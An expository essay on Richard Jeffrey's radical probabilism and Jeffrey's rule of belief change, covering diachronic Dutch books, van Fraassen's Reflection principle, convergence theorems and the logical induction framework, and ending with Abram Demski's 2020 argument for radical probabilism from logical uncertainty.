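# Radical probabilism: Richard Jeffrey's theory of belief change and Abram Demski's case for it

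## Jeffrey's rule and the view he built on it, 1957 to 2004

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) developed radical probabilism, the view that a person's probabilities can change rationally without that person becoming certain of anything. Earlier writers on probability had mostly assumed that people learn by becoming certain of some evidence and adjusting their other beliefs to fit it. Jeffrey began working on the problem in his 1957 doctoral thesis at Princeton, presented his alternative in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and was still revising it in a book published two years after his death. In 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argued on the forum LessWrong that the view suits reasoners who are part of the world they reason about.

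A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A person's conditional credence in H given E, written P(H | E), is their credence in H and E together divided by their credence in E. Under conditionalization, the textbook rule for learning, a person who becomes certain of E adopts their old P(H | E) as their new credence in H. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs 2018) gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Of those tested, 0.9% have the disease and test positive, and 5.85% test positive in total. A patient who learns for certain that their test was positive should therefore raise their credence that they have the disease from 1% to 0.9/5.85, or about 15%.

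Credences that break the laws of probability expose their owner to a sure loss. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are immune to Dutch books, or "coherent", exactly when they agree with some probability function. His result covers credences at a single moment, not how they should change over time, and the betting argument for conditionalization needs its own assumptions.

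Jeffrey set out to overturn a doctrine that the philosopher C. I. Lewis stated most sharply in a 1946 book: "If anything is to be probable then something must be certain." Lewis argued that a probability is always relative to some evidence. If that evidence is itself only probable, it needs further evidence, and unless the chain stops at something certain, nothing along it has any support. Lewis thought it stops at immediate experience. On his view, I may be wrong that the cloth is green, but hardly that it looks green to me. Conditionalization fits this picture well, because it treats all learning as starting with a proposition whose credence has gone to 1.

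### The cloth by candlelight

In Jeffrey's counterexample in *The Logic of Decision*, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The cloth looks green, but it might be blue or, less probably, violet. The person also has an estimate, for each colour, of how likely the cloth is to sell the next day.

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Chance of a sale, given the colour |
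|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Before the observer looks, their credence in a sale is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The observer has learned something and has good reason to think a sale less likely, even though no colour has reached credence 1.

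The three colours form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. For any partition E₁, …, Eₙ, Jeffrey's rule is:

new(H) = new(E₁) × old(H | E₁) + … + new(Eₙ) × old(H | Eₙ)

Jeffrey called this "probability kinematics". The law of total probability requires any coherent set of new credences to satisfy the same equation with new(H | Eᵢ) in place of old(H | Eᵢ). So the rule holds for every H exactly when the conditional credences have not changed, that is, when new(H | Eᵢ) = old(H | Eᵢ) for each member of the partition. This condition is called rigidity. If one member, say E₁, goes to credence 1, the other terms vanish and new(H) = old(H | E₁), so conditionalization is a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

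Rigidity is a substantive assumption, and it can fail. Suppose the look of the cloth also persuades the observer that, if green, it is an unusually handsome green with a 0.6 chance of selling. The credence in a sale is then 0.70 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.56, its original value. Both sets of credences are coherent, but Jeffrey's rule applied to the colours gives the wrong answer.

Even in the original example, rigidity holds in only one direction. The credence that the cloth sells, given that it is green, stays at 0.4, but the credence that it is green, given that it sells, rises from 0.21 to 0.67. Jeffrey's *Decision*, a chapter he put on his Princeton web page, makes the point generally and explains the mechanical metaphor. Kinematics treats rods and gears as perfectly stiff, so that motion at one end is transmitted undistorted to the other. Stable conditional credences correspond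 to the rods, and Jeffrey adds that the assumption holds only under normal conditions of use, like the load limit on a bridge.

### Order

A common objection is that the result of Jeffrey's rule can depend on the order in which a person applies it. Suppose A and B are correlated propositions, and a person has credence 0.4 that both are true, 0.1 that only A is, 0.1 that only B is, and 0.4 that neither is. A and B then each have credence 0.5. If an experience moves B to 0.6, Jeffrey's rule changes the four credences to 0.48, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.32, which raises A to 0.56. If a second experience then moves A to 0.6, B rises to about 0.623. If the two experiences come in the opposite order, A ends at about 0.623 and B at 0.6.

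| Procedure | Final credence in A | Final credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| B to 0.6, then A to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.623 |
| A to 0.6, then B to 0.6 | 0.623 | 0.600 |
| Odds on each multiplied by 3:2, either order | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The last row instead takes likelihood ratios as input. A likelihood ratio of 3:2 for B means that the experience was one and a half times as probable if B is true as if it is false, and the person multiplies the old odds on B by that ratio. The four joint credences get weights of 0.4 × 9, 0.1 × 6, 0.1 × 6 and 0.4 × 4, which come to 3.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.6 and total 6.4. A and B each end up at (3.6 + 0.6)/6.4, or 0.656, and the order of the updates makes no difference because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports the same contrast in general form and gives a case in which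 the second Jeffrey update overwrites the first.

I think most readers who work through the arithmetic would conclude that this is not a serious problem for Jeffrey. Moving A to 0.6 takes a likelihood ratio of only 33:28 when B has already raised A to 0.56, but 3:2 when A starts at 0.5. "Move A to 0.6" therefore describes weaker evidence in one sequence than in the other, so we shouldn't expect the two sequences to give the same result. The mathematician Carl Wagner argued in 2002 that Jeffrey's updates commute if we represent the same learning by the same ratio of new odds to old. The problem would not have come up if A and B had been independent to begin with.

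### Virtual evidence and where the numbers come from

The last row of the table shows Judea Pearl's method, which he calls virtual evidence. Pearl is the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The user adds a node to the network to represent the uncertain observation, without having to specify what the observation was, then states how probable it would be under each hypothesis and conditionalizes on the node in the ordinary way.

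Jacobs shows how different the two methods can seem. In the earlier medical test, if someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure it was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 15% plus a small amount for the negative case, or about 12%. Pearl's method, with the 80% entered as a likelihood ratio of 4:1, gives about 3%.

The fourfold disagreement about whether the patient is ill, 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's method, comes from reading one number in two ways. Positive results are rare here, with a prior credence of 5.85%. Multiplying those odds by four raises the credence in a positive result to only about 20%, and with that credence Jeffrey's rule gives Pearl's 3%. Conversely, raising the credence in a positive result to 80% would take a likelihood ratio of about 64:1, and with that ratio Pearl's method gives Jeffrey's 12%. So a doctor who hears "I'm 80% sure it was positive"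 needs to find out whether the speaker has already allowed for how unusual positive results are. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analysed and unified the two methods. They attributed the difference to how each method specifies the evidence. Jeffrey's specifies it by its effect on a person's beliefs, prior opinions included, while Pearl's specifies it by its strength alone.

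Jeffrey did not object to the ratio form. *Decision* includes a version of his rule that uses "factors", where a proposition's factor is its new credence divided by its old one. Under rigidity, the factor for H is the average of the factors for the Eᵢ, weighted by the old P(Eᵢ | H). In the candlelight case, the glance counts as virtual evidence in the proportions 56:20:3 for green, blue and violet. The factor for a sale is 0.75, which lowers its probability from 0.56 to 0.42, as before.

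Some disagreement remains about when to use Jeffrey's rule and when to use Pearl's. Jacobs thinks of Jeffrey's rule as correcting beliefs to fit a new state of affairs and Pearl's as improving them with further evidence, but admits that this guidance "remains vague". *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) connects Pearl's rule with judging an individual from a couple of tests and Jeffrey's with judging a population from many, but also leaves the choice open.

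Jeffrey's opponents can use virtual evidence against him, though. If one can always add a node and conditionalize on it, perhaps all learning is conditionalization, and Jeffrey was merely working with too few propositions. A 1982 result by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell partly supports this argument. They showed that, with finitely many possibilities, any shift in credences can be reproduced by conditionalizing in an enlarged space, provided the shift raises no credence from zero.

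Jeffrey's answer is that the person may never have had a credence in the added proposition. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), he borrows an example from Diaconis and Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, and you know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Your credences are about even. A few words in, you are 90% sure it's Gielgud. Something definite in the sound convinced you, but you can't describe it in a sentence you now fully believe, and you wouldn't recognize the (immensely long) sentence if someone wrote it out. You had no earlier credence in that sentence either, so you have nothing to conditionalize with. He remarks that the senses "are not telegraph lines". *Decision* has a more everyday case, in which Jeffrey and his wife gradually realize that the slight man shaking hands on Broadway is Mayor Dinkins. They had clues, such as police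 and cameramen, but each clue was itself an uncertain claim about people on a street.

This seems right as a description of people. Someone could still hold that an ideal reasoner would have the sentence, and that the enlarged model describes what such a reasoner would do. But it does show that a person can have good reason for a new credence without being able to state the evidence. That is enough to stop Lewis's regress, which depended on every probability getting its support from a further proposition.

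A harder problem for Jeffrey is that his rule starts from the new credences in the Eᵢ and contains no account of what they should be. Hartry Field tried to supply one in 1978 by assigning a fixed number to each kind of experience, so that the same look of the cloth would always multiply the odds by the same amount, whatever the observer believed beforehand. The order of the experiences would then no longer matter either. Daniel Garber replied in 1980 that this proposal goes wrong when an experience is repeated. The glance that took green from 0.30 to 0.70 multiplied the odds on green by about 5.4. A second glance with exactly the same look would multiply them again and take green to 0.93, and a third would take it to nearly 0.99, even though looking again in the same bad light teaches the observer almost nothing.

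Jonathan Weisberg raised a related worry in 2009. How an experience should change your beliefs depends on your other beliefs, and Jeffrey's rule has trouble accounting for this. Suppose that before looking, you regard the colour of the cloth as independent of whether the candle has a green shade. You look, and your credence that the cloth is green becomes 0.70. By rigidity, your credence in the shade given each colour doesn't change, so the shade is still independent of the colour. Then you learn that the candle had a green shade. You ought to become less confident that the cloth is green, but conditionalization leaves your credence at 0.70.

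The solution is to choose a finer partition that combines colour and lighting. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* replies to Weisberg in a similar way, by dropping his assumption that each experience comes with a fixed partition. Someone who already knows that the cloth is green but not how it is lit may learn only about the lighting from the same glance. This reply saves the rule, but the partition and the numbers now both depend on everything the person believes, and no existing formula determines them.

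### What Jeffrey required and what he left to judgment

Jeffrey willingly accepted that consequence. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he traces his view to a "teenage logical positivism" that took him to study with Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, but he gave up the positivist hope of a foundation in observation. He did not make his own rule the foundation instead. *Bayesianism with a Human Face* states exact conditions for each rule. Conditionalizing on E is correct if and only if E now has credence 1 and the credences conditional on E are unchanged. Probability kinematics is correct if and only if rigidity holds over the partition. Jeffrey writes that "neither is always right" and calls each formula unjustifiable where its conditions fail.

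Others had proved that, among all the credences that satisfy rigidity and match the new values for the partition, Jeffrey's rule gives those closest to the old ones, on various measures of closeness. Jeffrey took these theorems to show that the measures are sensible, rather than that the rule is compulsory. He thought the theorems might also suggest further principles for cases in which no useful partition is rigid. He specified "useful" because rigidity holds trivially over the finest partition, which lists every possibility separately, and to use that one, he says, "is simply to start over from scratch".

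Glymour, whose book Jeffrey was answering, takes a Bayesian to be someone who conditionalizes, and Jeffrey readily says he isn't one by that definition. His own Bayesianism comes from decision theory. It requires people to choose what maximizes expected utility by their probabilities and to keep those probabilities coherent, but the probabilities need not be complete. Someone with credence 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B may have no particular credence in both together, as long as any they adopt lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Jeffrey therefore represents a state of belief as a set of probability functions, without assuming that one of them is the true one.

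Jeffrey gives an example of reaching a credence without using either rule. Suppose you know that 7 of 10 past trials succeeded but not which ones, and you consider all ten and the next one equally likely to be successes. Your credences for the ten must add up to the expected number of successes, 7, so each is 0.7, and so is your credence that the next trial will succeed. You have to judge that the trials are alike, but you don't need a prior probability function or to conditionalize.

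The obvious objection to Jeffrey's view is that it permits any coherent set of credences, however absurd. Jeffrey compares this to fearing that people will wear absurd clothes if there are no laws about dress, and observes that chain mail is legal but city buses aren't full of people wearing it. He thinks people mostly form the opinions they do because they can't seriously entertain others. That is plausible as psychology, but it is a weak answer to someone who really does hold coherent but crazy credences, and Jeffrey doesn't claim that the probability axioms would correct such a person.

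Jeffrey also took up changes of mind that come from thinking. Glymour had pointed out that conditionalizing on something already certain changes nothing, yet Newton's theory gained support when it turned out to explain tides that people had long known about. Garber's remedy was to treat "the theory implies this fact" as a proposition that a person may not know at first and later discover. Jeffrey, with help from several colleagues, added a theorem. Discovering that the theory implies the truth about the tides supports it if you weren't already sure that it implied nothing false about them, and if learning that it implied something or other about them would not have made you doubt it.

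In his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), Jeffrey handles the same problem with two successive updates, one for the fact and one for the logical discovery. Fitelson (2005), reviewing the book, was not persuaded that the extra machinery was needed. On Fitelson's reading, Jeffrey went beyond conditionalization because learning need not bring certainty and because the learner may have no sentence in mind that expresses what was learned. Neither reason obviously applies when someone proves that a theory implies a known fact, and Garber's simpler treatment already supplies a sentence expressing that discovery.

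Later readers have mostly accepted what Jeffrey said about judgment. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, calls Jeffrey's position antifoundationalist because it denies both that learning has an ideal unbiased starting point and that only certainties can justify a change of belief. Bradley goes beyond Jeffrey's rule by allowing a change to begin in a conditional credence. For example, a cloth merchant who hears that green is in fashion may become more confident that a piece of cloth will sell if it is green, without changing any opinion about its colour. Bradley argues that some such changes are basic, meaning that conditionalizing on facts does not explain them, and he offers a separate model for one kind. He also argues that rigidity can fail because a change in ordinary credences gives a person grounds for revising conditional ones. He concludes that the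 conditioning rules are tools in an "art of judgment" and that treating them as valid rules of inference is a mistake.

In *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, Lyle Zynda (2006) argues that Jeffrey's permissive doctrine can meet two charges. The first is that Jeffrey cannot consistently call probabilities subjective and also think some judgments better than others. The second is that decision theory on his terms has no normative force. Much of the argument depends on Jeffrey's idea that coherence is a kind of consistency, and his own example of credences of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B shows what coherence requires. Someone with those credences who learns that A and B cannot both be true must change at least one of them, though which one is for that person to judge. The credence in their conjunction must now be 0, but the original credences require it to be at least 0.1.

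## What coherence over time requires, 1973 to 2016

De Finetti's theorem leaves open how a person's credences may change over time, and the best-known answer favours conditionalization. The philosopher David Lewis (no relation to C. I. Lewis) devised a betting argument that anyone who plans to update in some other way is open to a sure loss. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973, crediting Lewis, whose own version did not appear until 1999.

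### The Lewis–Teller argument

Suppose someone is following a horse race. E is the proposition that the favourite drops out, and H is the proposition that a particular outsider wins. The agent has credence 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but plans to have credence 0.5 in H on learning E, where conditionalization requires 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three trades, each of them fair by the agent's credences at the time:

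- Today the agent pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true. The bookmaker will cancel the deal and refund the money if E is false.
- If the agent learns E, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents.
- Today the agent also pays 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if E is true.

| Agent's gain or loss | E true | E false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H, bought and sold back | −$0.10 | $0.00 |
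| Side bet on E | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

The ticket on H costs the agent 10 cents if E is true, and the side bet spreads that loss so that the agent loses money whether or not E is true. If the agent planned to move above 0.6 instead, the bookmaker would reverse the two trades in the ticket on H and keep the same side bet.

The argument assumes that the agent will become certain of E or certain that E is false, though that certainty may be mistaken. Michael Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, allows for mistakes by making the later trade conditional too. The bookmaker now offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents whatever news arrives, but this sale is also void if E is false. An agent who is wrongly certain that E is false thinks the offer costs nothing, and accepts it. The agent loses 5 cents in every case.

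An agent who never becomes certain of E can also lose money through the same conditional sale. Suppose a rumour will move the agent's credence in E to 0.8 or to 0.2, and the agent plans to lower the credence in H given E from 0.6 to 0.5 either way. A sale at 50 cents, void if E is false, is still fair by the new credences, so the agent again loses 5 cents. To avoid this loss, a plan that the bookmaker knows must be rigid, meaning that it leaves the conditional credences unchanged. But the argument gives no reason for the credence in E to go to 1, and an agent who plans to use Jeffrey's rule avoids the loss just as one who plans to conditionalize does.

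The bookmaker also has to know the plan, or at least which way the agent will depart from the old conditional credence. If the credence in H given E might go up to 0.7 or down to 0.5, and nobody can tell which in advance, the bookmaker doesn't know whether to sell or buy the ticket first, so the argument can't start. Many ordinary changes of mind are like this, because people seldom have a settled policy for every possible experience.

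Brian Skyrms's *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006) shows that a betting argument for Jeffrey's rule needs the assumption that you learn only about p. Suppose you will learn whether p is true the day after tomorrow, and everything you learn before then bears only on p. Your credence in q is 0.9 given p and 0.2 given not-p, so your final credence in q will be either 0.9 or 0.2. Tomorrow's credences in p and q must lie on the straight line between the two possible end points. If your credence in p is 0.5 tomorrow, your credence in q must be 0.55, which is what Jeffrey's rule gives. Without the assumption that you learn only about p, there is no such argument for Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms adds that there is then no argument for conditionalizing on p either, even if you become certain of p. I think this is the fairest way to compare the two rules, since each needs an assumption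 about what you did not learn.

### Bets on one's own future credence

Coherence limits what an agent can expect of its future credences, even if it has no plan for updating them. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in H today and thinks that tomorrow's credence is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, which gives an expected value of 0.6. Today the agent pays a bookmaker 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true. It also accepts 60 cents in return for a promise to pay the bookmaker tomorrow at its new credence, either 80 or 40 cents. Tomorrow the bookmaker buys the ticket back for that same amount. Tomorrow's payments cancel, so the agent loses 10 cents whichever credence it ends up with.

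If c is the new credence, the agent's total is −0.70 + c + 0.60 − c = −0.10, a loss of 10 cents whatever c is. If the expected credence had been higher than 0.7, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades. The agent can avoid this kind of sure loss only if its present credence equals its present expectation of its future credence. Mathematicians call a sequence of quantities with this property a martingale.

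The proof makes no assumption about how the agent learns. It also establishes a requirement beyond rigidity. An agent who satisfied rigidity by keeping every conditional credence fixed would still lose money if they were sure that their credence in E would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 tomorrow.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a stronger condition, which he called Reflection. On learning that your future credence in H will be r, you should adopt r now:

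P(H | future credence in H is r) = r

The martingale condition follows from Reflection by averaging over the possible values of r, but an agent can satisfy the martingale condition and violate Reflection. For example, an agent might have credence 0.5 in H, expect to be at 0.8 or 0.2 tomorrow with equal probability, and regard the difference as noise. They would stay at 0.5 if told that tomorrow's credence will be 0.8. A bookmaker can use the Lewis–Teller argument against them, with "tomorrow's credence will be 0.8" in place of E. The agent sells a conditional ticket on H for 50 cents and, if tomorrow's credence is 0.8, buys it back for 80 cents. A side bet spreads the 30-cent loss so that the agent loses 15 cents in either case.

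Skyrms derives Reflection from a general fact about markets. If tomorrow an apple will cost $1 or $2 and an orange will cost $1 either way, nobody should sell apples at $1 and buy oranges at $3 today. A trader could borrow an orange, sell it for $3, buy two apples and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow the apples would be worth at least $2, more than enough to replace the orange. In general, such trades are impossible exactly when today's prices are a weighted combination, with no negative weights, of tomorrow's possible price lists.

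Suppose ticket A pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in H is 0.8, and ticket B pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in H is 0.8 and H is true. Tomorrow either both tickets will be worthless, or A will be worth $1 and B 80 cents. Today's price for B must therefore be 0.8 times the price for A, and that ratio is today's credence in H conditional on tomorrow's credence being 0.8.

Skyrms assumes no rule of belief change here, though he assumes that the truth about everything eventually comes out and all bets are settled, perhaps on "Judgment Day". He also points out that one can describe any coherent change as conditionalizing on a proposition about what one's new credences will be. This does little to support C. I. Lewis's view, because Lewis wanted the certainties to be about experience.

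Rescorla reports that most philosophers still reject Reflection, because people sometimes expect misleading evidence or expect to handle good evidence badly. He thinks the betting argument is at fault, because it works only if the bookmaker can tell what the agent's new credence is. In the example above, suppose the new credence is 0.8 but the bookmaker misreads it and doesn't sell the ticket back. If H is false, the agent keeps the 50 cents and wins 15 on the side bet. Rescorla proves that agents who conditionalize but violate Reflection can avoid a sure loss if they can be mistaken about their own credences. His proof covers only learning in which some proposition goes to credence 1, and he leaves open how such agents fare when they learn in Jeffrey's way.

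This is a good objection to Reflection as a rule for people, who often don't know their own credences to the nearest tenth. It has less force against Skyrms's use of the idea, because in his market credences are posted prices that anyone can read.

### Convergence, and where it stops

The martingale condition also limits how often an agent can expect their credence to swing back and forth. Suppose a trader buys a ticket that pays $1 if H is true whenever the agent's credence in H falls below 0.4, and sells it whenever the credence rises above 0.6. Each round trip makes at least 20 cents, and the trader can lose at most 40 cents, on a ticket not yet sold. The martingale condition requires the agent to expect no profit from this trading. The agent must therefore expect at most two round trips on average (0.40/0.20), and must give probability 0 to an endless series of them.

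The same reasoning applies to every other pair of levels. Combining the results for all pairs gives the martingale convergence theorem, which implies that the agent must be certain that their credence in H will settle to some value. Skyrms had applied theorems of this kind to Jeffrey's view in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994).

Combining the pairs takes some care because there are infinitely many of them. The usual theory of probability assumes that if every event in an infinite list has probability 0, the probability that at least one of them happens is also 0. De Finetti didn't accept this as a requirement of coherence, because the betting argument for it needs infinitely many bets at once. Purves and Sudderth (1976), in *Some Finitely Additive Probability*, extended many of the classical limit theorems to a weaker theory closer to de Finetti's. Sandy Zabell (2002), in *It All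 Adds Up*, used that approach to recover a version of the convergence result for radical probabilism without the assumption de Finetti disputed.

The guarantee of convergence depends on the agent's own credences. An agent at 0.4 can give at most a 2/3 chance to reaching 0.6, because its expected future credence must be 0.4. The chance of then falling back to 0.4 is also at most 2/3. Twenty such moves in a row have a probability of at most about 0.0003, and an endless series has probability 0. But none of the moves is incoherent. If the evidence happens to come in that order, the agent's credence will swing forever, and no bookmaker will have a sure profit from it. The agent gives convergence probability 1, but the theorem doesn't cover sequences of events to which the agent gives probability 0. It also doesn't guarantee that the credence will settle on a good value.

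### Prices for logical sentences

These results also assume that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability every day, which requires the agent to know all of logic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a coherent person must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. By de Finetti's standard, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from the agent just by knowing a theorem that the agent doesn't know. Jeffrey's treatment of Newton and the tides dealt with the discovery of one implication, but it didn't provide a general theory of what to believe before finding a proof.

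*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed such a theory. It treats credences as prices in a market that opens once a day. Each sentence of a formal language has a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true, and the ticket's price on day n is the reasoner's credence in the sentence on that day. A "deductive process" adds theorems to a list, which by day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

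A trader is a program that chooses what to buy and sell each day based on the prices so far. The time it takes to produce its strategy for day n must grow no faster than some polynomial in n. Its holdings on a given day have a value under each way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed by that day. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

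For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one ticket a day. It would risk a limited sum until the sentence appeared on the deductive process's list, and make 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Ten tickets on one sentence at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists the theorem that at least one of the two sentences is true, the tickets are worth at least $10, even if no proof ever shows which one is true.

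The logical induction criterion is weaker than de Finetti's because it considers only bookmakers with limited computing time and forbids only unlimited losses. A logical inductor can have incoherent prices on any given day and lose some money because of them.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

The trades depend on the day's prices, and the prices depend on the trades. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Suppose each price rises by the number of tickets a trader would buy at that price, or falls by the number the trader would sell, but stays between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. For example, if a trader buys 0.7 − p tickets at price p, the fixed point is 70 cents, where it buys none. If it always buys one ticket, the fixed point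 is $1, where it can't make a profit.

The algorithm searches for prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore less than $1 over all days. To handle every trader, it combines them into one, giving each a budget and a weight. The weights shrink quickly enough to keep the combined losses below $2. If any one trader could exploit the market, its fixed share would make the combined trader's profits unlimited. Since the combined trader never makes as much as $1, no trader exploits the market.

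Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every price, so the market could not settle on one. With continuous traders, a workable price always exists, and the prices of a sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents.

### What the traders enforce

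The argument for convergence uses the same trade as before. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The trader could hold only one ticket at a time, because buying 10, then 100, then 1,000 would make its possible losses unlimited. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of every sentence must converge. Unlike the martingale result, this one holds even for events the reasoner gives probability 0. In the limit, the prices are also fully coherent.

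Calibration works in a similar way. If 90% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turned out to be true, a trader who bought them all would make an average of about 10 cents on each. The theorem applies to sequences of sentences that a program can list efficiently and that the deductive process eventually proves or disproves. If the proportion of truths among the sentences priced near 80 cents in such a sequence converges, it must converge to 80%.

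The proportion of true sentences may not approach a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences, and so on. The sentences in each batch are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is very hard to compute. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but each new batch is so large that the overall proportion of truths swings widely. Here the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps coming back to the price.

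The market can also set reasonable prices long before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For large n, the market will price "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, even if running the program would take vastly longer. If nobody has an efficient way to predict certain late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

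None of this requires prices to change by conditionalization. They change when a new theorem appears on the list, and also when the traders have had longer to compute. One can still conditionalize, since the prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for a deductive process with that sentence added.

### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor satisfies the martingale condition approximately. For an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, the gap between today's price for the nth sentence and the market's expectation of its price on some later day shrinks to zero as n grows. But full Reflection would be a mistake, because a sentence can be true exactly when its own price on some future day is below 50 cents. A reasoner who followed Reflection and learned that this price will be exactly 50 cents would adopt a credence of 0.5, but the sentence would be false at that price,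 so the right credence is 0.

Skyrms's derivation assumed that tomorrow's market would know its own prices exactly. A market with that knowledge has no coherent price for this sentence, because it would know the sentence to be true at any price below 50 cents and false at any other. Rescorla doubted perfect self-knowledge because humans are fallible, but this obstacle is logical and would affect any reasoner that can refer to its own credences.

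Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the exact condition with one that takes effect gradually as the future price passes a threshold. Roughly, given that a later price will be above 95 cents, the market values the sentence at 95 cents or more today. For the self-referring sentence, its credence is near 0 if the future price is exactly 50 cents, and about 0.5 if the price is only extremely close to 50. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), describes logical inductors as placing "strong trust in their own reasoning process". That description is fair, apart from the exception for self-reference.

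The algorithm is computable, but its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by testing one list after another against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra sentence. It doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Since only unlimited profits count as exploitation, a reasoner could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still meet the criterion. No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long one must wait before its price stays above 99 cents, because such a program could be used to decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

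## Demski's argument of 2020

Demski came to radical probabilism through logical induction. He thought LessWrong's readers had missed that theory's main lesson, that a rational agent can change its mind without conditionalizing. Jeffrey's philosophy let him explain the lesson with fewer technicalities. He gave a talk on it to 40 people over Zoom on 21 June 2020, and Demski and Pace published a transcript five days later. The full essay, *Radical Probabilism*, followed on 18 August, and a parable, *The Bayesian Tyrant*, two days later.

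### Five assumptions

Demski borrows Jeffrey's name "dogmatic probabilism" for the view that every rational change of belief is conditionalization. *Radical Probabilism* breaks that view into five assumptions:

1. **Dynamic Belief.** A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. **Static Rationality.** At any one time, those beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. **Empiricism.** The only reasons for changing beliefs are observations, meaning propositions that the agent learns.
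4. **Dogmatism of Perception.** Once the agent has learned an observation, its credence in that observation is 1.
5. **Rigidity.** Observing a proposition doesn't change the credences conditional on it.

Jeffrey, too, thought conditionalizing was correct when Dogmatism of Perception and Rigidity both hold. Empiricism is the further claim that there is no other rational way to change beliefs.

Radical probabilism keeps Dynamic Belief and Static Rationality, though a logical inductor satisfies the second only approximately. It no longer requires the other three, and instead requires that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against the agent. The agent may still conditionalize and be certain of things. The only single change that Demski rules out completely is raising a credence from 0.

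In a comment on the transcript, Demski sorts the possible cases by whether one proposition, learned for certain, sums up everything the agent learned, and by whether the agent knew in advance how it would respond.

| | Learns one proposition for certain | Changes a credence without reaching certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knew how it would respond | Must conditionalize | Must use Jeffrey's rule |
| Didn't know | Almost any change is allowed | Almost any change is allowed |

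Demski uses the term "fluid updates" for belief changes that break rigidity and that the agent could not have predicted. At the talk, Phil Hazelden asked what happens if somebody else can predict them. Demski agreed that this person could take the agent's money, just as someone who already knew the result of a race could take money from a perfectly rational bettor. He doesn't count this as a Dutch book, because the bookmaker is using knowledge the agent lacks.

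### Thinking longer

Demski's main reason for accepting fluid updates is logical uncertainty, the uncertainty that more computation could reduce. Suppose someone asks you whether 8,633 is prime. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime, so 11% is a sensible first credence. You see that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it, which raises your credence to about 41%. Neither do 7, 11 or 13, which raises it to about 58%. Much later you try 89, which goes in exactly 97 times, and your credence drops to 0.

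You observed nothing new about the world during this process. A fully coherent agent would have had credence 0 from the start, so the usual theory doesn't explain why 58% was a reasonable credence halfway through.

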